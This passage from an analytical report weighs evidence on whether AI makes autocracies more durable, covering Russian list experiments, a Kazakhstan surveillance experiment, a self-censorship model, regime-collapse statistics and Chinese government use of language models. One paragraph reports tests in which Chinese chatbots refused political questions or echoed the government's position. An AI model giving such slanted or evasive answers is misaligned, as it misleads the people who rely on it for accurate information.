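Frye and colleagues ran the same experiment on Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians have no obvious reason to lie about. His support also fell, from 56% when people answered directly to 34% when they answered by list. Support for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, fell by 22 points too. The likely cause is artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount as a list gets longer, whatever the extra item is. Subtracting the drop in Castro's support from the drop in Putin's gives a rough estimate of how much people were hiding.

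| Survey | Putin, asked directly | Putin, by list | Putin's gap (points) | Castro's gap (points) | Left over (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 86–88% | 79–81% | 5 to 9 | 9 | −4 to 0 |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19 to 23 | 22 | −3 to 1 |
| June 2022, lists of politicians | 84% | 63% | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| June 2022, lists of statements | 84% | 55% | 29 | 31 | −2 |

The figures in the last column show no clear rise between 2015 and 2022, although the Russian state became far more repressive. This is only weak evidence against the brittle camp's prediction, because each figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points or more, which could conceal a sizeable increase. The subtraction also assumes that lists deflate everyone's support equally, and Frye and colleagues accept that they may not. On balance, they think Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested. His approval when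 people are asked directly has stayed high since. IStories (2024), a Russian investigative outlet, reported that Levada's monthly polls put it at 85–87% in 2024.

In early 2021, just after the state jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, they found that about a fifth of Russians supported him by either method. If the lists deflated his support by 12 points, as they did for the Communist presidential candidate Pavel Grudinin, his real support was close to a third. In that case, Putin's popularity could have been mostly genuine even though many people hid their sympathy for his best-known opponent.

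Deflation on the Russian scale could also erase a 14-point gap in the Chinese results and shrink a 28-point gap to about 6 points. Asking people in China about Castro, both directly and in a list experiment, would help show whether similar deflation occurs there.

### What a reminder of surveillance does

All these surveys measure the gap but don't show what caused it. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment that varied one possible cause. It was run online in November 2023 with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where hundreds had died in mass protests less than two years earlier. One group read ordinary survey instructions. Another also read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, and a third read that encryption would keep their answers confidential.

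Everyone then judged whether each of four things was justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and, as a harmless comparison, working more than 50 hours a week. They could also choose "prefer not to answer".

Reminding people of surveillance raised refusals to answer the three political questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Most of the effect came from the question about protest, where refusals rose from 28.6% to about 32.5%. The reminder did not change refusals on the question about working hours. Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else, although those who followed foreign media were more willing to answer in general. Karpa notes that the others may already have been too guarded for a reminder to have much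 effect.

The three-point effect is small, but it measures only how a short reminder text affected people who already lived under surveillance. More than a quarter of those who didn't get the reminder also refused to answer the political questions. The experiment therefore can't show how much silence years of monitoring have produced, or whether AI adds more than older methods.

The promise of encryption had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that people may react more to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the promise was less striking than the warning. People may also not have believed the promise. That would be a problem for list experiments, which also work only if people trust that the list protects them.

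### How silence sets in

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, offer a mathematical model of how people come to censor themselves. Each person has a level of dissent they would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a degree of boldness, meaning how much they care about expressing it. The state chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. If every offence carries the same punishment, a person speaks freely when

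boldness × (desired dissent − tolerated dissent) > severity × chance of being seen

and otherwise says only as much as the state tolerates.

Suppose someone has a desired dissent of 0.8 and a boldness of 2, in a country that tolerates 0.3. The left side is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the model, bolder statements are easier to spot, so with surveillance at only 0.2, the chance of being seen is already 0.84. If severity is 1.1, the right side is 1.1 × 0.84 = 0.92, and she speaks. If the state raises surveillance to 0.8, the chance of being seen rises to 0.96 and the right side to 1.06, which is more than the left. Her expressed dissent then drops in one step from 0.8 to 0.3, although her opinion hasn't changed. If many people are near this tipping point, a modest increase in surveillance can therefore open a wide gap between what people think and what they say.

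If punishment instead grows with the offence, mild critics may speak their minds, while people with stronger views tone them down without falling silent. An observer would hear plenty of grumbling but underestimate how angry the angriest people were.

Daymude and colleagues also simulate a state that starts out moderate and learns by trial and error, keeping any change that lowers the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run with 100,000 people, the state first became more tolerant, because punishing almost everyone would have been too great a burden. It then gradually lowered its tolerance while increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment. People dissented slightly less at each step, until only the boldest were still speaking out. Punishments rose briefly as the state targeted them, then fell as they too went quiet.

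In this model, political arrests can fall because people have become too afraid to dissent, so arrests are a poor measure of contentment. The outcome also depends on how people respond early on. In simulations where people were bold enough on average and wanted a moderate amount of dissent, the state almost never managed to silence them and ended up tolerating nearly all dissent.

Daymude and colleagues' model explains how a gap opens between the discontent people feel and the dissent they express, but it can't show whether that gap endangers the state. In the model, only expressed dissent harms the state, so hidden anger has no effect on it. People also don't respond to one another, so one person's protest can't prompt others to join, as it can in threshold models. The model therefore supports the brittle camp's account of growing silence but not its prediction of sudden collapse.

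### When the measuring stick bends

List experiments depend on privacy, which better surveillance may destroy. Suppose a regime's true support is 50%, 90% claim to support it, and a list experiment finds 65% because some people don't trust the list either. The measured gap between claimed and true support is then 25 points. If surveillance makes people more nervous and the list finds 80%, the measured gap falls to 10 points, although the true gap is still 40. The durable camp would see the shrinkage it predicted, but the gap would have shrunk only because people had become more afraid of the survey.

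Distrust makes list estimates of support too high, while artificial deflation makes them too low. Placebo questions like the one about Castro can reveal deflation but not distrust, because nobody has a reason to lie about Castro. Carelessness was also a problem in the 2020 Chinese surveys. On a harmless test list, about half of respondents gave a count that didn't match their own direct answers, although excluding them barely changed the results.

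Some researchers have tried to measure attitudes without relying on stated opinions. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used a test that infers attitudes from how people automatically associate the government with good or bad words. It found that Chinese people had an implicit trust in their government that was unrelated to the trust they reported. But people who have learned that criticism is dangerous may also have learned to link "government" with "good" quickly, so the test may not separate trust from practised caution.

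Many people decline to take surveys. In Frye and colleagues' surveys, the share who agreed to take part was 54% in June 2021 and 43% in June 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, although it had been nearly as low, at 45%, in November 2020. If discontented people are more likely to refuse, both the direct question and the list experiment overstate support, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Governments can also stop the surveys. Political surveys continue in China despite a tighter research climate under Xi, according to China Leadership Monitor. But a regime that allowed surveys in calm years and stopped them before a crisis would leave no survey data for the period when it was most needed.

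### Would a wide gap predict collapse?

Even a perfect measurement of the gap between what people think and what they say in public might predict very little. Communist governments in Eastern Europe ruled for about four decades over populations that hid much of what they thought, and then most of those governments fell within months of one another. A survey that correctly found a wide gap in 1975 would not have helped predict when they would fall. To learn whether wide gaps raise the risk of collapse, researchers would need comparable measurements from many autocracies, taken years before some of them fell. The existing surveys cover few countries and use methods too different for their results to be combined safely.

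A wide gap is also compatible with the durable camp's claim that hidden discontent doesn't matter if people can't coordinate. To test that claim, surveys should ask people what they think their neighbours believe. If most people privately oppose the government but think few others do, learning how many agree with them could quickly change their behaviour. If they already know that others agree and still don't protest, fear or the lack of a way to organise is stopping them, and more evidence of discontent would have less effect.

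What people believe others think may also affect their private opinions. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022), in *Endogenous Popularity*, note that autocracies with popular leaders tend to last longer, and raise the possibility that a leader gains support by seeming popular. That support could be sincere when pollsters measure it but fade once people learn that others have turned against him. A list experiment would find no gap between stated and private support in such a country, because people would still be answering honestly.

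## How long would it take for collapse rates to show a difference?

The direct test of durability is to compare the collapse hazard, the yearly probability of losing power, in autocracies that rely on AI with the hazard in those that don't. Protest counts and surveys are indirect evidence. Few autocracies fall in any one year, so comparing hazards would probably take decades. The countries that adopt AI also differ from the rest in ways that affect their survival, so AI might not be the cause of any difference in hazard.

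### How often autocracies fall

Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 that ruled for a combined 4,587 years. In 2010, 54 were still in power, so about 226 had collapsed, or roughly 5% a year. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, extend the data and find 41 collapses from 2001 to 2017, a lower rate of 3.8% a year, excluding regimes that foreign invaders toppled.

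The risk varies a great deal with who rules. About 2% of monarchies fell in a typical year, compared with about 13% of military regimes, in which a group of senior officers governs. The median regime lasted 14 years. For military regimes and personalist ones, in which one person makes the decisions, the median was eight years.

Military rulers have the most guns but last the shortest time. Geddes, Frantz and Wright explain in *Military Rule* (2014) that officers care about keeping the armed forces united, and will often negotiate a return to barracks when politics threatens to split them. Military rulers who later created a civilian party survived about three times as long as those without one. Firepower alone has therefore been a poor guide to durability, although an army of obedient drones would not split in this way.

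Changes in the mix of regimes can look like an effect of technology. According to Frantz and colleagues, the typical dictatorship governed for about a decade between 1946 and 2000, and for almost 25 years since then. That fits the view that technology makes autocracies more durable, but military regimes had been dwindling since the 1980s. Suppose military regimes fail at 13% a year and all other autocracies at 3%. If the military share drops from 30% to 10%, the average failure rate falls from 6% to 4%, even though no regime has become less likely to fail.

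### Coups, uprisings, invasions and negotiated exits

Between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third of the autocracies that fell, and protests ended 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended only 9%, while protests ended 23% and elections about as many. Frantz and colleagues add that many of those elections took place amid mass protests. AI could affect coups, protests and elections differently.

Coup plotters are easier to watch than a whole population because they are few and mostly work for the state, but some of them may run the surveillance system. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, point out that research on digital repression has focused on ordinary citizens, even though regime insiders oust most authoritarian leaders. AI might also change who the insiders are. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that China's state-backed AI firms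 could give Xi Jinping a new base of support and more freedom from the established elite.

The two camps disagree most directly about popular uprisings, because only those who think AI makes autocracies durable expect it to prevent the rare large uprising that brings down a government.

Domestic surveillance offers little protection from a foreign army, so a regime's fall to an invasion is weak evidence of whether AI helped it control its own people. Foreign intervention may also remove a leader without ending the regime. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and six months later Kaire was still discussing how regime insiders might use his removal to gain influence. The raid alone would not count as a collapse under the coding rules of Geddes and colleagues.

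In a negotiated exit, rulers accept an election defeat or change the rules themselves. A ruler who trusts his surveillance system has less reason to bargain, but if it shows that he is about to lose, he may leave early, while he can still get good terms. AI could therefore change how regimes end without changing how often they end. That would matter to the people living under them because, in data from Geddes and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of uncoerced exits led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five exits involving force.

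Combining all these routes can hide a real effect. If AI halved the risk of both coups and uprisings but changed nothing else, the overall risk of collapse would fall by only about 16%, since those two routes accounted for 32% of collapses in 2001–17.

### How many collapses a test would need

Suppose half of the 92 autocracies the V-Dem Institute counts rely heavily on AI, and that this cuts their yearly chance of collapse from 4% to 2%. We should then expect 0.92 collapses a year among those 46 countries and 1.84 among the other 46, or about 2.8 in total.

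The number of collapses matters more to such a study than the number of countries, because a country that survives adds little information. A standard formula from medical statistics, which David Schoenfeld developed for comparing survival in two equal groups, gives

collapses needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln(hazard ratio))²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when AI makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. The hazard ratio is the hazard with AI divided by the hazard without it, and is 0.5 here. The formula gives 65 collapses, which would take about 24 years at 2.8 a year, so a study that began now would report around 2050.

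The wait depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Yearly hazard without AI | Yearly hazard with AI | Autocracies relying on AI | Collapses needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 46 of 92 | 17 | 7 |
| 4% | 2% | 46 of 92 | 65 | 24 |
| 4% | 2% | 20 of 92 | 96 | 29 |
| 4% | 3% | 46 of 92 | 379 | 118 |
| 4% | 8% | 46 of 92 | 65 | 12 |

If AI cut the collapse rate of autocracies to almost zero, the evidence would begin to show within a decade. If AI doubled the rate, the difference would also show fairly soon, because collapses would happen more often. A modest effect in either direction could go undetected for a century, and by then the technology would have changed.

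Studying one route to collapse at a time makes the wait longer. Uprisings cause about a quarter of collapses, so at the recent rate of collapse it would take about a century to detect that AI had halved the risk of an uprising. Studying all collapses together would take even longer if AI affected only coups and uprisings. Detecting the resulting 16% drop in the overall risk of collapse would require about 1,000 collapses, or about three centuries of data.

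The count of 92 autocracies is also generous. Democracy Without Borders reports that it includes 57 electoral autocracies, which hold elections that fall short of democratic standards, and 35 closed ones. If a researcher studied only the closed autocracies, so that the regimes were more alike, the study would take 62 years instead of 24. Frantz and colleagues use a stricter list, which leaves out very small countries and some countries in civil war. Their figures imply an average of about 63 autocracies a year, in which case the study would take about 34 years.

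A looser definition of collapse would produce more events. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, record 925 regimes in the countries and years where Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. Djuve and colleagues divide the Iranian monarchy of 1925–79 at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. They also count the few months between the Shah's flight and the founding of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. Nearly twice as many regimes would shorten the wait, but some of the extra endings would be changes the rulers made themselves, sometimes only to strengthen their hold on power.

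Counting irregular changes of leader instead would not give many more events either. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) found 45 between March 2001 and March 2014 in up to 168 countries, including democracies, which is fewer than four a year.

These calculations assume that collapses are independent, but they often come in waves. Fewer than a third of the communist regimes in power in 1988 survived the next few years, and counting each failure as independent evidence would overstate the evidence about communism. Autocracies that buy AI from the same supplier might share the same weaknesses. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, had installed surveillance equipment in more than a dozen authoritarian countries by 2020. If a fault in one system, or a newly discovered way to evade it, led to several collapses at once, researchers would have fewer independent cases than the number of collapses suggested.

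An average hazard can also hide the effect the brittle camp predicts. Suppose each autocracy faces a severe shock in one year out of ten. Without AI, the hazard is 3% in a calm year and 13% in a shock year. With AI, it is 1% in a calm year and 31% in a shock year. Both averages are 4%, so a study that ignored shocks would find no difference however long it ran. Researchers would have to compare regimes facing similar shocks. On these numbers, about nine of the 92 autocracies would face a shock each year, and about two of those nine would fall.

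### What one quiet country shows

People who think AI makes autocracies durable often point to China. But a single survivor provides very little evidence about its own risk. If a regime has a constant yearly hazard h, the chance that it survives n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. The highest hazard that would still leave a 5% chance of survival is approximately

h = 3 ÷ n

The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the yearly hazard of something that has not yet happened by dividing three by the number of years observed. After 15 years without a collapse, the limit is 20%, or 18% if calculated exactly. That is higher than the 13% for military regimes, the most fragile kind of autocracy in the historical data. A regime that fragile would still have about a one in eight chance of lasting 15 years.

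Even ruling out an annual hazard above the recent average of 4% would take 75 years without a collapse. The Chinese Communist Party, in power since 1949, has just passed that mark. But it had no real AI for most of those years, so its survival is evidence about the party but little evidence about AI.

Pooling countries helps lower the upper limit on the yearly collapse rate. If ten autocracies that relied heavily on AI all survived for 15 years, that would make 150 years of rule without a collapse, and the limit would fall to 2%. This would be convincing only if someone had chosen the ten in advance. If commentators pick examples of successful AI autocracies after watching them survive, they will find zero collapses because of how they picked.

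### Why users and non-users are hard to compare

Even 65 collapses would answer the question only if the two groups were alike in everything except their use of AI. Drug trials assign treatment at random, but governments decide for themselves whether to use AI, and some of the reasons for their decisions also affect whether they survive.

Rich and well-organised states can install AI earlier and use it better, and they are less likely to fall even without it. Djuve and colleagues find that low income and slow or negative growth both predict regime breakdown, and that low income is strongly related to popular uprisings in particular. If we simply compared the collapse rates of states with and without AI, we would therefore mistake some of the stability that comes from being richer for an effect of AI.

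Fear of unrest biases the comparison in the other direction. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) describes a model in which governments decide how much to spend on preventive repression based on what they expect their opponents to do. Su (2025), in *When Do Nondemocracies Legalize Online Information Control?*, similarly interprets restrictive internet laws as an attempt to deter opponents before they organise. If threatened rulers buy the most surveillance, autocracies that use AI may fall more often than others even if AI helps every one of them, because they were at higher risk to begin with.

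These two biases could cancel out, but we can't assume they will. A researcher can adjust for income, which is fairly easy to measure, but adjusting for a ruler's private estimate of the danger he faces is much harder.

A regime's age can also bias the comparison. Suppose half of all new autocracies have a 10% chance of collapsing each year and the other half have a 2% chance. The average starts at 6%. After 20 years most of the fragile regimes have collapsed, and the average among the survivors is about 3%, although no regime has become safer. If governments tend to adopt AI once they are well established, AI will seem to have made them safer. Comparing regimes of the same age removes some of this bias, but an old regime that adopts AI may still differ from an equally old one that doesn't.

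The technology would also change during the study. A government that "used AI" in 2015 might have had software for matching faces and filtering posts, while one in 2026 could use language models to read whole conversations. If AI had no effect in the first half of a 24-year study and halved the hazard in the second, the hazard would appear to fall by about a quarter on average. Detecting a drop of that size would take more than a century, and by then most of the comparison countries would presumably have adopted AI too.

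More years of data make the estimate more precise but do not remove these biases. Studies are therefore especially valuable when something other than the ruler's own choice determines who gets the technology.

### What the estimates show so far

Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression helps autocracies survive. Their index combines experts' ratings of six practices: monitoring, censoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and providing state-controlled social media. They compared the index with regime collapses from 2001 to 2017, controlling for factors including income, regime type, regime age and the state's technical capacity. They used each country's rating from the previous year because experts rating a year already know how it ended. For example, Tunisia's score dropped sharply in 2011, the year its dictator fled.

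In comparisons between regimes, those scoring one unit higher on the index had a yearly hazard about 1.3 percentage points lower. That difference is large relative to the average hazard of 3.7%, and it grew from about one point early in the period to nearly two at the end. People who argue that AI makes autocracies durable could fairly cite it as support.

But the result was not statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used two more conventional statistical methods. When they compared the same regime at more and less digitally repressive times, the estimated effect was close to zero. That comparison removes lasting differences between countries, such as a strong ruling party or a long tradition of policing, so those differences may explain the first result. However, repression within one country usually changes slowly, so the comparison might miss a real effect.

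The study also had too few collapses to settle the question. By Schoenfeld's formula, 41 collapses divided between two equal groups would be enough to reliably detect an effect only if digital repression cut the hazard of collapse by about 58%. A version of the formula for indexes suggests that reliably detecting an effect as large as the study's estimate would take about 62 collapses, and more after adjusting for other differences between countries.

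Protests are much more common than collapses, and the evidence on them was stronger. In a typical year, 58% of the autocracies in the study had at least one protest. When a regime's digital repression rose by one unit, the chance of a protest fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. Torture and political killings tended to increase along with digital repression, which suggests that digital tools were helping governments find people to hurt rather than replacing violence.

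The brittle camp would predict fewer protests with no clear change in the hazard of collapse. But we should expect the same result if digital repression does reduce the hazard and the study had too few collapses to show it. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore probably close to 1.

The index is also a poor measure of AI. A government can score highly by switching off the internet, which requires no machine learning, and Frantz and colleagues note that Eritrea and Tajikistan repress more than their technical capacity would suggest. The Tunisian regime that fell in 2011 had the third-highest average score, after North Korea and Turkmenistan. Its fall shows that heavy digital repression can fail, but most of the tools that Amodei and the brittle camp are arguing about did not yet exist.

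Newer data would allow a longer test. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein 2026) has separate measures of digital repression and the capacity for it from 2004 to 2024. If autocracies kept collapsing at the 2001–17 rate, there would have been about 50 collapses in those 21 years. That is still short of 65, and most of those collapses would have come before governments had large language models.

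## Do autocracies that rely on AI make fewer policy errors, or larger ones?

Governments make thousands of decisions for every one that topples them, so the quality of their decisions might show AI's effect decades before collapse rates could. A policy error is a decision that was poor given what its makers could have known at the time, however it turned out. People who think AI makes autocracies durable expect fewer errors, while those who think it makes them brittle expect routine government to run smoothly, with an occasional enormous mistake.

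### How false reports get into the models

Farrell and colleagues begin by comparing machine learning to government. Both involve making a guess, checking the result and adjusting the next guess. Democracies learn the results of their policies from voters, journalists and the opposition, but autocracies silence most of these people and rely on officials whose careers depend on what they report.

For decades, Beijing rewarded local officials for economic growth. Officials often manipulated the figures, or pursued quick growth and left long-term problems to their successors. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some moved villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics, and the villagers later became poor again. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Wuhan's government kept reporting "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. China had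 built an online disease-reporting system after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but it was little help when local officials chose not to use it.

A model trained on such records learns the falsehoods along with the facts. Its designers also have to give it a goal, which under an autocrat will reflect what the leader already believes. Suppose police use past arrests to train a model that identifies likely dissidents. Officers who follow the model go back to the groups they used to arrest and arrest more of them, and the new arrests seem to prove the model right. The people it targets could protest or go to court in a democracy, with some chance of success, but in an autocracy they mostly keep quiet, and the officials who might notice the error share the prejudice behind it. If the state also uses AI to delete complaints, the leader can no longer learn from them which policies are failing.

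More data from the same source may not make a model more accurate. Farrell describes a test by Eddie Yang of a Chinese company's censorship model, in which adding censored posts barely improved accuracy, while adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

### What officials can't easily falsify

The best reply from those who think AI makes autocracies durable is that, if AI can make sense of data that officials don't handle, a ruler can learn what is happening without asking anyone whose promotion depends on the answer. A county chief who can alter a harvest report would struggle to alter satellite images of the fields or the card payments of a million shoppers.

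The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) encourage agencies to predict disasters from combined satellite and ground-sensor data, and to inspect bridges and gas pipes with drones and cameras. China's housing ministry plans an "urban vital-sign monitoring network", according to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026).

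AI can also audit what people write. Xinhua's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026) reports that a language model in the city of Hefei has checked about 36,000 tender documents for public contracts since the start of 2025 and flagged 3,264 questionable clauses. In two supposedly independent bids for a sewer project, it found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typos, which are hard to explain innocently. Local officials say such alerts have helped them solve 324 cases of collusion. When human experts reviewed 657 of the projects the system had monitored, they unanimously accepted its findings in 91% of them. That percentage doesn't measure how many corrupt bids the model missed, and Xinhua is a state news agency quoting the people who run the system.

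The Hefei model checks companies and minor officials on behalf of their superiors. Cowhig (2026), in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, an introduction to a translated Chinese essay, points out that the results of such audits depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. A county chief can't audit the ruler, so AI could remove much of the petty falsification Farrell and colleagues describe while leaving the leader's favourite projects unexamined. Satellites can also show that a factory has gone dark, but not what its former workers think of the policy that closed it.

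### Why a frightened ruler may want a weaker adviser

Good data helps only if the ruler lets competent people interpret it. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin explain why a ruler might not let them.

In their model, a ruler doesn't know whether he is currently vulnerable. He can take a costly precaution that always keeps him in power, or save the expense and fall if he was vulnerable after all. An adviser can tell him which situation he is in, and the adviser's competence, θ, is the chance of reading the signs correctly. But an adviser who sees danger can also say that all is well, let the ruler fall and collect a reward from the opposition. If the ruler survives anyway, he punishes the adviser. With q as the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, an adviser who has seen signs of danger lies if

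reward > wage + [(1 − q) × (1 − θ) ÷ (q × θ)] × (wage + punishment)

Treason is more tempting to a competent adviser because he is less likely to betray a ruler who then survives. Suppose q is 30% and the punishment is as bad as losing twice the wage. An adviser who is right 95% of the time can be 89% sure that the danger he sees is real, and will betray the ruler for any reward above 1.4 times his wage. One who is right 80% of the time can be only 63% sure, so he needs a reward of about 2.8 times his wage.

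How much this worries a ruler depends on what happens to him if he loses power. If he has executed his rivals, his successor will probably execute him, because he would be dangerous to spare. Repression therefore makes losing power more dangerous for him, so he chooses a less able but more loyal adviser. He also has no reason to stop repressing, because he can't undo his reputation. Egorov and Sonin call the result "degenerate autocracy". They accept that some dictators appoint able reformers late in their rule, as Francisco Franco did in Spain in the late 1950s, but note that his repression had fallen sharply by then. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov says that China used to avoid this pattern by changing its president every ten years, and that Xi's removal of the term limit may have ended that protection.

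In the model, a ruler who fears betrayal is rational to choose a less competent adviser, because that makes him less likely to lose the next power struggle, even though it leads to more false alarms and wasted precautions. But he relies on the same adviser for other questions, such as the strength of a foreign army, where nobody is tempted to betray him. The catastrophes come from mistakes on those questions. A regime's policy errors could therefore grow while its ruler became safer from his own circle.

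Egorov and Sonin don't discuss AI, but their model suggests it could have two opposite effects. In it, more effective repression leads to less competent advisers, except in regimes whose rulers spare their rivals. If surveillance makes repression more effective, we should expect worse advice. But the opposition can't tempt a machine with a reward, so a ruler who trusted an AI adviser could get competent advice without risking treason, and the spiral might stop. He would still have to trust the engineers who ran it, since anyone able to change its answers could betray him as a human adviser could.

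### Why the average error is misleading

The two camps could agree on the average cost of a state's errors and still disagree about its future. In the invented example below, one state makes ten small errors a year. Another makes none but has a 5% chance each year of a disaster that costs a fifth of its national income.

| | Many small errors | Few very large errors | First state after adopting AI |
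|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors a year, each costing 0.1% of income | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Yearly chance of an error costing 20% of income | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Average yearly loss | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Chance of at least one disaster in ten years | 0% | 40% | 18% |

The first two states lose the same amount on average, but only the second risks a loss that could bring down its government. The second state has a 60% chance of getting through a decade without errors, in which case it would look like the better-run country. In the last column, AI halves the first state's small errors but adds a small risk of disaster. The state's average loss falls, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that AI had improved its government.

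A useful measure therefore has to capture the largest errors, or the habits that produce them, such as slowness to correct mistakes. For each policy that went wrong, a researcher could record how long the government took to change course after someone in the state first warned about it. If AI helps rulers learn, that delay should shrink. Policies the government has not yet corrected must stay in the data, with the time since the first warning counted as a minimum delay. Otherwise the worst failures will drop out, and the state will seem to correct its mistakes faster than it does.

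The size of policy reversals is easier to observe. Large reversals would fit the "threshold whiplash" that Anastasopoulos and Lian predict. A government that abruptly drops a rule, as China did with zero-COVID, has probably ignored bad news for a long time, whereas one that relaxes it gradually has probably been taking bad news into account along the way.

### What budgets reveal

Chan and Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, looked for this pattern in the budgets of 28 Chinese provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012. They calculated the yearly percentage change in each spending area's share of the budget, so a rise from 20% to 21% counts as a 5% change. These changes should follow a bell curve if a government keeps adjusting to new information, whereas a government that ignores problems until they become urgent produces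 a great many tiny changes and a few huge ones.

L-kurtosis measures how strongly the changes cluster at those extremes. A bell curve scores 0.12. In the democracies that Chan and Zhao used for comparison, national budgets scored between 0.37 (the United Kingdom) and 0.54 (the United States). The Chinese regions averaged 0.87. Hong Kong's score fell from 0.71 in 1946–85 to 0.49 in 1985–2007, as its political system opened up. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil* (Rey, Epp and Baumgartner, 2015) reports a modest change in the same direction in Brazil's budgets after its transition to democracy.

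Within China, regions with fewer labour disputes had more erratic budgets. The correlation was −0.276, meaning that in about 64% of pairs of regions, the one with fewer disputes had the more erratic budget, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Chan and Zhao treat disputes as warnings that prompt officials to adjust early, so leaders in regions with few disputes get too little warning. If that is right, AI that quietens workers will make policy errors larger. But richer industrial provinces may have both more disputes and steadier budgets for unrelated reasons.

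A jump in spending may also be a sound response to an earthquake or a new epidemic rather than an error. An autocrat can sometimes respond faster than a democracy because nobody can block him. The study is most useful as a baseline from before language models. If AI improves the flow of information, these scores should fall in the regions that use it most.

### Checking official figures from space

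Satellite records of night-time light offer a check on official growth figures because governments find the light hard to fake. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, which covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, Martinez (2022) found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of a true growth rate of 2% reported as 2.7%. Over 20 years, that would make the official economy about 15% larger than the real one.

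In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, Martinez says that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption but avoid inflating trade figures, which outsiders can verify. An earlier version of his paper found more exaggeration in years of low growth, when a ruler presumably most needs the truth. These findings partly support both camps. Independent data does restrain officials, as the durable camp says, but they may instead falsify whatever the sensors don't cover.

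The gap between official and independent figures can't show whether the ruler is deceived, because he may know the true figure and publish a false one. If his government stimulates the economy when night-time lights grow dimmer, even though official growth is steady, he probably has better figures than he publishes. If AI gave him accurate private figures and he kept publishing false ones, the gap would stay the same and outsiders would miss the improvement.

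### What Chinese agencies use language models for

By early March 2025, within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, 72 Chinese provincial and city governments had deployed it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. Most early uses were clerical, such as answering residents' questions and helping businesses fill in forms. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, officials in Shenzhen's Futian district claim that they now prepare customised documents in minutes instead of five days, and sort public requests with 95% accuracy, up from 70%. These gains are not evidence that the district makes better policy decisions.

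In its guidelines, the Cyberspace Administration of China invites agencies to use models to judge whether policies are working, based on public feedback, market reactions and economic indicators. But it evidently shares some of the worries of those who think AI makes autocracies brittle. It limits models to a "supportive" role, warns against "digital formalism", in which agencies adopt technology for show, and suggests checking one model's output against another's.

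Comparing models will catch random mistakes but not ones that all the models share. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The chatbots refused to answer or gave answers that matched the government's position, in every language tested. Agencies may have versions with fewer restrictions, but under the guidelines they should use only products registered with the internet regulator for common tasks such as drafting documents. An official who asks one of these products why a policy is unpopular may get an answer that repeats his own ministry's public statements.

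The guidelines also tell county governments to use the models their superiors provide instead of building their own. This saves money, but it may replace many small errors with one large one. When a thousand counties make different mistakes, some do well and the others can copy them. If they all rely on models with the same flaw, they all make the same mistake, and no county does well enough to reveal it.

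Officials still have incentives to write false reports. The Star's *More red tape, less progress* (2026) reports that *Banyuetan*, a magazine affiliated with Xinhua, interviewed local officials this year and found that the system still valued paperwork and compliance over results. Steven Hai, who studies technology at a university in Suzhou, told Sixth Tone that generative AI has made it easier to copy from one government document into another. If officials use models to write reports and their superiors use models to summarise them, leaders could receive far more documents without learning anything new.

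### Judging decisions fairly

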